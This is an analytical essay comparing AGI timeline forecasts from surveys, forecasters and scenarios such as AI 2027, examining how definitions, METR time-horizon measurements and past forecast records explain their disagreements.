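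Electrification is the usual precedent. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which is partly why those gains took two to four decades to appear in manufacturing.

Narayanan still holds this view. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself (Narayanan, 2026). He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

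The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas separate capability from its effects even more sharply in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They agree that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Amodei has spoken of 10% to 15%, and both forecasts are compatible with AGI in 2028. Over 15 years, growth of 4.5% a year would almost double the economy, while 10% a year would quadruple it.

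A gain in AI capability can shrink before it reaches customers. Suppose AI lets a software company write three times as much code, but coding is a quarter of the work of a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. By the formula that METR applied to coding and research, the company would ship only about 1.3 times as many releases (3 to the power 0.25). A forecaster who assumes that useful software increases as much as code output will expect economic effects too early.

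Electrification may still be a poor guide to how quickly businesses would adopt AGI. Businesses have to reorganize around today's AI because it can do only parts of a job. A system that could learn a whole job might join a company much as a remote employee does, by reading its documents, answering messages and attending calls. Missing abilities may therefore explain some of the slow adoption so far, and adoption could speed up once AI has them. Settling legal responsibility and earning customers' trust would still take time.

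Slow adoption across the economy also wouldn't stop AI from speeding up AI research, because only a few companies need to use it for that, and they already do. In an exchange around the start of 2025, Kokotajlo dismissed the objection that AI was too unreliable for wide use. He had always expected AI to be unreliable in the near term, and thought it would become reliable after it had taken over AI research.

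Cotra gave the objection more weight. She had expected a product that could book flights and reserve restaurants to arrive before models could do hour-long coding tasks, and it hadn't. She told Kokotajlo that if such assistants had appeared in 2024, the two of them would probably have counted that as at least some evidence for shorter timelines, so their absence had to be at least some evidence for longer ones. She put the effect at one to five years. Kokotajlo expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little from their absence in 2024.

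### What each argument delays

| Argument | What it delays | After the events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't produce new research results | Nothing | Refuted |
| Models don't learn on the job | Any AGI that has to do whole jobs | Still true, but Patel no longer expects it to last |
| Models lack physical skill | Only definitions that include physical work | Still true |
| Gains don't carry over to judgment | Superhuman AI Researcher, full AGI and TED-AI, more than the Automated Coder | Open: the successes were mostly in checkable work |
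| The last tasks are the hardest | Definitions that allow few gaps | Weaker for programming, open elsewhere |
| Computing power can't keep growing as fast | Capability, mainly after 2030 | Growth slowed, but progress didn't |
| Adoption takes decades | Use and economic effects | Open: Moll and Imas still expect growth below 10%, despite the leap in capability |

All the remaining arguments about capability would be much weaker if AI took over AI research and progress then sped up enormously. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this happens within three years without a large increase in computing power, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, according to Patel.

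That probability alone has a large effect on the timeline. If we put Erdil's probability at 15% and assume that such a speed-up would bring full automation before 2040, his median of 2040 implies a 41% chance of full automation by that year without the speed-up. Someone who kept the 41% but gave the speed-up a 55% chance would put the chance of full automation by 2040 at about 74%. That person could agree with Erdil about memory, judgment and the last tasks and still have a much shorter timeline.

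## Compare forecasts at the same capability level

If forecasters disagreed only about what AGI means, they would give similar dates for any milestone they all defined the same way. Forecasters who give dates for two capability levels also show how much time they expect between the two, which readers can't learn from a single AGI date.

### From eight-hour tasks to AGI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about two capability levels in the same survey. The first was an AI model achieving 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The second was AGI, for which LEAP sets a far more demanding threshold. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Both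 groups therefore put AGI about 20 years after the software level.

The panelists also forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, yet by answering 2030 the experts allowed three to four years for them. The superforecasters allowed one to two years. Some panelists may have expected progress to stall, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. Others may never have compared their two answers, and the medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent.

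On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to what the panel expected for the end of the year.

It is less certain that models have reached eight hours. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, in line with METR's latest trend, it passed eight hours in early October 2026. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will pass eight hours in late February 2027.

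Another estimate starts from METR's November update, which Faisal reports as showing a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. METR's headline horizons are for 50% success. On the invented curve from earlier, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to 10 hours at 80%, but the real curve may be flatter. When LEAP's survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If that eightfold ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now five hours. Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for September, far above both figures.

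Even a direct measurement of eight hours would leave some doubt. If METR's human timings are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true value could be from 3.5 to 18 hours. METR had also timed people on very few tasks of that length. Still, models have probably reached the level or will within months, at least a year before the superforecasters' date and about three years before the experts'.

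The early arrival of AI that can do eight-hour software tasks doesn't necessarily mean AGI will come sooner. Experts who expect AGI 20 years after that milestone should now move their date to 2046 or 2047. Those who chose 2050 because they expect AI to be slow at learning law, sales or management have little reason to change it, and should conclude that the gap between the milestone and AGI is about 23 years.

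### The distance between levels

Other forecasters expect much less time to pass between levels.

| Forecaster | Lower level | Higher level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Eight-hour software tasks at 80%: 2030 | LEAP's AGI threshold: 2050 | 20 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks at 80%: 2028 | LEAP's AGI threshold: 2047 | 19 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs | AI outclasses the greatest minds in nine fields out of ten | 4 years |
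| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI: probably by the end of 2027 | Full AGI: 2030–2033 | 3–6 years |
| Metaculus users (mid-2026) | "Weak" AGI: September 2027 | "Strong" AGI: November 2030 | 3 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (August 2026) | Automated Coder: November 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | 1 year |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher: May–November 2027 | TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | Roughly a year or less |

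Adding the last two rows gives a gap of at most about two years between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. The sum is rough because it combines forecasts from before and after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to move all their dates earlier.

Forecasters in the table seem to roughly agree on when AI will reach the next capability level but disagree on how long it will take to get from there to the top level. All the dates for lower levels fall between 2027 and 2030, while the gaps range from months to 20 years.

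However, the lower levels differ in difficulty. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of about a work-year, or 2,000 hours, which is eight doublings beyond eight hours. If the horizon reaches eight hours in 2030, the LEAP experts' date, and then doubles every seven months, it would reach a work-year in about 2035. If the experts expect slower doubling, as their answers suggest, it would take longer still. They therefore seem to expect the Automated Coder at least seven years later than Kokotajlo does. The dates look similar only because his is for a harder level. The reading doesn't fit the public either, whose median for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'.

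The higher levels don't match either, but here the mismatch makes the disagreement larger. TED-AI has to equal top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures Project expects the harder level about 20 years before the LEAP experts expect the easier one. But LEAP also requires a commercial product at a limited cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These differences might explain several years of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all 20.

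Metaculus's levels are hard to compare with the others because its strong AGI must be able to assemble a model car. The gap between its weak and strong AGI therefore partly measures progress in robotics. That gap is about as long as the shortest one Legg expects between minimal and full AGI, but only by coincidence.

Even when forecasters are predicting the same capability levels, we should expect them to differ by more years on a distant level than on a near one. Suppose two people disagree only about the pace of progress, and one expects everything to take five times as long. If the faster forecaster expects the next level in one year and the top level in five, the slower one expects them in five years and 25. They differ by four years on the next level and by 20 on the top level.

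Comparing the two steps within each forecast is more informative. The LEAP experts expected eight-hour tasks in four years and AGI 20 years after that. Legg expects minimal AGI in about a year and full AGI three to six years later. In August, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in 15 months and a Superhuman AI Researcher 13 months later. The steps differ in size between forecasts, so this comparison is rough. But only Kokotajlo's second step is shorter than his first, which fits his view that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If he is right, AI will move quickly between capability levels that look far apart today.

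### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Legg's forecast for minimal AGI and the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI are about 23 years apart. Legg's forecast for full AGI, 2030 to 2033, is for a capability level closer to LEAP's. Using it instead reduces the gap to 17 to 20 years, so by this comparison the difference in definitions explains only three to six of the 23 years.

The calculation can also start from when the LEAP experts would expect minimal AGI. If they said 2037, they and Legg would be ten years apart on minimal AGI, and the difference in definitions would explain the other 13 years. Both calculations are sound, but they give different answers because Legg and the experts disagree about how many years separate the two levels. The share of the disagreement that comes from definitions therefore depends on which calculation is used.

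In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all, disagreement". They write that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They trace the remaining disagreement to whether current approaches can lead to AGI, how fast capabilities will grow, and how quickly society will change as a result.

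Some of the remaining difference between forecasts comes from how questions are worded rather than from considered disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Rewording the milestone itself can have a larger effect, as the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL shows. Comparing forecasts at the same capability level therefore also requires using the same question wording.

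Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same capability definition and similar models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters used the same definition of an Automated Coder and versions of the same model. Their medians were still more than two years apart, and the dates by which they were 90% confident ranged from 2030 to 2070. In November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, their medians for a Superhuman AI Researcher were within about six months of one another. The two ranges aren't exactly comparable because the milestones differ, but the new evidence seems to have brought the forecasters closer together than their shared definition had.

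### Three forecasts of the same milestone

In their 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. All three have given newer forecasts, though not for exactly the same milestone.

| Forecaster | 99% of remote jobs, as of 2023 | Newer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 years (2027) | TED-AI around the end of 2027 or in 2028 |
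| Ajeya Cotra | 13 years (2036) | About 2031 (as of early 2025) |
| Ege Erdil | 40 years (2063) | Full automation in 2040 |

Kokotajlo has ended up close to where he started, after putting TED-AI at 2030 for part of 2026.

Cotra's 2031 date is inferred from a comment she made around the start of 2025. She said her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI's performance on tasks that take a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She also said they were similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt, who placed himself halfway between her 2023 view (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (4 years). He meant the geometric mean, which is about seven years. Her current date may be earlier still. In January 2026, she forecast that the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised that forecast to more than 100 hours.

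The three forecasts are now much closer together in years. Kokotajlo and Erdil were 36 years apart in 2023 and are now at most 13 years apart, since Erdil's 2040 forecast is for a harder milestone. But in 2023 Erdil expected to wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo, and the ratio may be no smaller today, because Kokotajlo now expects to wait one or two years and Erdil up to 14. As an event approaches, forecasts of its date can move closer together even if the forecasters still disagree just as much about the speed of progress.

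Kokotajlo and Erdil had also forecast when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. A reader of the dialogue, Vasco Grilo, cites medians of 2031 for Kokotajlo and 2177 for Erdil. Kokotajlo's date is four years after his forecast for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, and Erdil's is 114 years after his. Their estimates differed tenfold on how long it would take AI to reach that capability, and nearly thirtyfold on how long the increase in energy use would take after that.

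Both men gave dates for the same two milestones, so their forecasts give better evidence than the table of gaps does that forecasters disagree most about the later stages. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, and an economy of self-replicating robots within about three years after that. But energy use is an effect of AI that also depends on how fast people or machines can build power plants, so the larger disagreement isn't only about capability.

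Grilo tried to turn the difference into a bet. If energy use grew at a steady rate from 2023 to reach 1,000 times its starting level in 2031, it would be 32 times its 2023 level by 2027, so Grilo offered €10,000 at even odds on that figure. Kokotajlo replied that he expected growth to explode after AGI rather than proceed steadily, so he expected the same energy use in 2027 as Grilo did. People who disagree widely about what follows AGI may therefore agree about everything they could observe beforehand, which makes it hard to tell early who is right.

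### Forecasts that assume the capability arrives

Forecasters can also agree on a capability level by assuming that AI reaches it, and then say what they expect to follow. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters in a pilot study published in August 2025.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The participants gave one unconditional probability and others that assumed AI had reached particular levels in AI research. They also forecast four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year.

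| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events, without assuming any acceleration | Over 18% | Below 0.5% |

Assuming that AI could do the month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do them would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

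Most of the convergence came from the superforecasters, whose median more than doubled while the experts' barely changed. If success at such projects makes acceleration more likely, the experts should also have raised their estimates, unless they had already assumed that success. Some may have, but with eight people a median can also stay the same while individual answers change a lot. METR calls its statistics fragile and treats the results as only suggestive.

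Other assumptions were less helpful. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because many participants already expected models to reach the top score by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

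The two groups still disagreed about the extreme events when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Both raised their estimates by similar factors, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates remained low. For example, tripling both groups' probabilities would raise 18% to 54%, but 0.5% to only 1.5%.

Part of this gap arose because the participants were not all imagining the same AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. But the superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would have such extreme effects, and a better definition of the acceleration would not have settled that disagreement. They expected physical and technical barriers to limit AGI, and people to intervene.

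### Agreement about today's AI

*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compared August surveys of Anthropic's staff and of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

Ignorance of what AI can do today therefore can't fully explain the public's lower expectations. But the staff are not a neutral comparison group, because they chose to work at an AI company, may have seen unreleased models and have a financial interest in rapid progress.

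The surveys are also a weaker test of a shared definition than the 2023 dialogue, because "Nobel-level discovery" is open to interpretation. Some respondents may have imagined an AI working entirely alone, and others a tool like AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Employees who see AI used in research every day could easily interpret the phrase differently from other people. Still, a gap of 52 percentage points seems too large to come from the wording alone.

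### Why definitions matter more as AGI approaches

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets nearer. Legg's forecasts illustrate why. In 2009 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, which was then 19 years away. A gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would have lengthened that wait by 16% to 32%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any 19-year forecast. He now expects minimal AGI in about a year, so the same gap makes full AGI four to seven times as far away as minimal AGI.

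A government that wants to prepare for full AGI but plans around Legg's date for minimal AGI would finish several years early. If it instead used his date for full AGI to prepare for minimal AGI, it could be several years late for the first large effects on jobs. Neither mistake would have changed what the government did in 2009.

As systems get closer to AGI, they are also more likely to meet some definitions and fail others, as GPT-6 Astra does. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, this period will be short, because a system that meets nearly every definition could follow within two years. The LEAP experts' dates imply that people could argue for decades about which systems count as AGI.

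### The costs of forecasting by level

Replacing the word AGI with a precise capability level makes forecasts easier to compare and score, but companies can train for any test that outsiders can check. One participant in the pilot expected this to happen with RE-Bench, even if nobody intended it, and compared it to teaching to the test in schools. A model could then reach the level without the broad skill that made it interesting. Sarma and colleagues report that AI often saturates leading benchmarks within two years of their release, and that test material often leaks into training data. They recommend tests that change regularly and that independent organizations keep secret. Secrecy doesn't help if the test is too narrow, as Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests.

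Another problem with capability levels is that AI doesn't advance through them one at a time. A model can do some tasks that belong to a very high level while still failing others that belong to a low one. A single date for "Expert AGI" doesn't show which skill will reach that level last. Forecasting each ability separately would show this, but readers would have to compare ten dates instead of one.

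The capability levels are not evenly spaced either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, unlike temperature, where each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found uneven steps in difficulty among METR's tasks. We can often tell which of two levels is harder, which is enough to show that the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts disagree. But we can't tell how much harder it is, so a 20-year gap in one forecast and a one-year gap in another may cover very different amounts of progress.

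Finally, people may mistake a low capability level for a high one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Such a horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours, not what someone who already knows the job could do, and most jobs also involve dealing with other people.

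The LEAP experts seem to have distinguished the two levels, since they forecast AGI 20 years after AI can do eight-hour tasks. The 20-year gap may prove far too long, but reaching the lower level early is only weak evidence that it is. Models doing whole jobs to a professional standard would be stronger evidence, but none of the six that Hong tested in November 2026 did so on Epoch AI's own work.

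## Check past forecasts against what happened

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many have put it about 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—Or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, the most common answer. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

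Ninety-five predictions over about 60 years is a small dataset, and it includes only people who chose to name a date in public. But some newer group forecasts fit the pattern. Experts in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 2046, AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave 2047, and LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 2050, each 24 years ahead. The milestones differ, so the exact match is a coincidence. Metaculus's median for strong AGI doesn't fit the pattern, because it is now less than four years away.

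A forecast that always puts AGI the same number of years away isn't necessarily mistaken. Suppose AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already arrived. The median forecast would then be 20 years away every year until it arrived. There would be a one-in-eight chance that AGI still hadn't arrived after 60 years of such forecasts, which is unlikely but plausible.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself in a way all sides would accept. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, and people disagree about whether the other forecasts came true. In 2024, for instance, Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on LessWrong, marked this "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Forecasts of measurable capabilities are easier to score.

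### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. On May 8, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. The estimates of today's 80% horizon discussed earlier start at about five hours, so all three medians were almost certainly too low.

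The groups probably all made the same mistake. They disagreed by years about when models would reach an eight-hour time horizon, but on this question they all stayed close to the old seven-month doubling time, which was already out of date.

Cotra also started from the trend. When she made her forecast in January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours. Cotra reported in March that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the dataset's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Reaching 24 hours by December would have taken only one doubling in ten months, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

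METR's November results put the leading models' time horizon at about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her median was too low, but she had given about a 20% chance to a result at least that high. Her March guess may be too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be around 85 hours at the end of the year. With timing errors of the size ErnestScribbler considered, that figure could be anywhere from 37 to nearly 200 hours, so METR may never be able to determine whether her March guess was too high.

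Cotra also predicted that her colleagues would struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure the best models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

### Predictions that came true late

Forecasts for 2025 often overestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded were also too optimistic about AI, though several of the misses look different a year later.

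| Prediction | Deadline | At the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning in many fields | End of 2025 | 37.2% | 74.2%, with tools, in November 2026 |
| An OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | None solved | Newer OpenAI models did so in September 2026 |

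Anthropic reported the figure for its code in its October 2026 securities filing and the exam score when it released Claude Fable 5.2. Neither result matches the prediction exactly, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant and a model that can use tools has an advantage on the exam. Still, these forecasters were right about what AI would be able to do, though they expected it roughly a year too soon.

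jessicata points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so a collection of such predictions will contain too many overestimates. A survey that asks everyone the same questions avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes one, and its respondents made errors in both directions. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

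Even a prediction with a clear deadline can be hard to score if it leaves out the success rate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so he was right if succeeding half the time is enough. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was just over three hours.

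### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether debate would bring forecasters closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discuss long-term risks for four months. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, the two groups still disagreed on most questions at the end, most of all on AI.

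| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median date for one system that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The four tests resemble those in Metaculus's strong AGI question, but *Montezuma's Revenge* replaces the model car. At most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of them specialized in AI. Those five gave a 9% chance by 2030.

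One team in the tournament attributed its disagreement over dates to two ways of reading history. Members who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others argued that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had overlooked the difficulties. This second group treated the kind of record that Armstrong and Sotala had compiled as evidence for a late date. The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

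By 2025 the institute could score some of the shorter-term questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, superforecasters more than experts. But across all the subjects scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

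The Olympiad result favors the experts by a ratio of 8.6 to 2.3. If this were the only evidence, a reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now give the experts' view about 79% of the weight. But even the experts gave the result only an 8.6% chance, and a group can be better at predicting mathematics scores without being better at predicting AGI.

The forecasts for AGI were also unstable. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly, which is a harder milestone than most. It also offered no reward for accuracy. Either difference could have lowered the answers, so it isn't clear which forecast to score in 2050.

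### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives figures for particular months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares those figures with what happened, using a "pace of progress" multiplier. At 1x, a measure is on schedule, and at 0.5x it is moving half as fast as in the scenario.

The simplest way to compare the pace of real events with the scenario's is to divide the time a development took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, it reached $500 billion two months later, in June. In reality, it took six months, until October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

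In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures and got about 65%. Grouping similar predictions before averaging gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the grouped figures more informative.

To turn a pace into a date, one stretches the scenario's calendar. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, after 33 months. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives these dates:

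| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this slowdown moved their range from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

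In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from their no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was among the worst misses. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by then, but the actual figure reached only 74.5%. The scenario's description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, unlike the next chapter, in which China merges its AI companies' efforts into a national project.

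Their largest error in August was about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. One of them later thought they should perhaps have left this measure out, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That is a good reason, but it would have been more convincing before they knew the result. They are grading their own work, and each choice like this can change the total.

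The result also depends on the baseline. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

A changed baseline can badly distort the grade for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research. Suppose the scenario had AI's contribution rise from 10% to 20% over a year. If the true figure rose from 5% to 10%, it doubled as predicted but only reached the scenario's starting point, so it would be graded as no progress. Something similar happened after a METR study led the forecasters to lower their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. Uplift therefore got a grade of 17%, which one of the forecasters, in a discussion at Second Thoughts, attributed mostly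 to the lower starting point rather than slow growth.

In November 2026, the grade for research speed went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Using METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was accelerating progress as much as it does in the scenario in April 2027, 24 months after publication. Only 19 months had passed, so this implies about 126% of the scenario's pace. In February, the pace was 17%, which put AI's effect on research speed less than two months into the scenario. That effect probably did grow a lot in those nine months, but much of the 22-month jump must come from the change in how they measured it.

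The November figure also covers only one company and one aspect of the scenario, so it doesn't replace the overall grade of 70% to 90%. But it matters more for what happens next, because the scenario's later events all depend on AI speeding up research.

Another fast forecast is further behind on revenue. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites $60 billion as the most generous estimate for March 2026. It marks as still open his forecast of AGI by 2027, meaning models that do an AI researcher's work.

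### Forecasters who changed their minds

A group's median can move because different people are answering, so individuals' records are often more informative. Most forecasters who have published several dates moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, as language models improved quickly. During 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, though Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, revisions were again toward earlier dates. Some of these people changed their definition of AGI between forecasts, so the size of each move is less reliable than its direction.

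News coverage can make a forecast revision look final. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029 at the time, mid-2028 by April, and November 2027 by August.

A forecaster who has taken all available evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Anyone who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Repeated moves in one direction therefore suggest that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news.

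This rule applies to probabilities, not to medians. The invented forecaster with a constant 3.4% annual chance of AGI is right to move the median a year later each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Repeated moves to later dates may therefore only mean that time has passed without AGI.

Moves toward earlier dates are harder to excuse. Cotra's median went from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, 2036 in 2023 and about 2031 in early 2025, although she didn't always forecast the same milestone. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, three earlier moves in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so such a run is weak evidence against any one forecaster. The same run in many forecasters adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all reacting to the same AI models.

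In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the revisions of November 2026 were mostly overdue. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company was already saying about its pace. But he also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Past underreaction doesn't show how far to move a forecast next, since the forecaster may already have caught up. Forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2024 and lengthened them in 2025 would have done worse by assuming that the first trend would continue.

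### Why a beaten benchmark isn't AGI

When AI passes a benchmark sooner than forecasters expected, they may have misjudged the pace of AI in general, or only how well it would do on that sort of test. The early result alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose someone expected AI to pass a benchmark in four years and AGI to arrive in 24, and AI passed the benchmark in one. If everything is moving four times as fast as expected, AGI would arrive six years after the forecast was made. If the benchmark was just easier than it looked, AGI would still arrive about 24 years after the forecast.

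Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example of the second kind of error. Its author expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, they were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. The author did conclude that progress this year would be faster, but much of the surprise was about which tasks suit AI.

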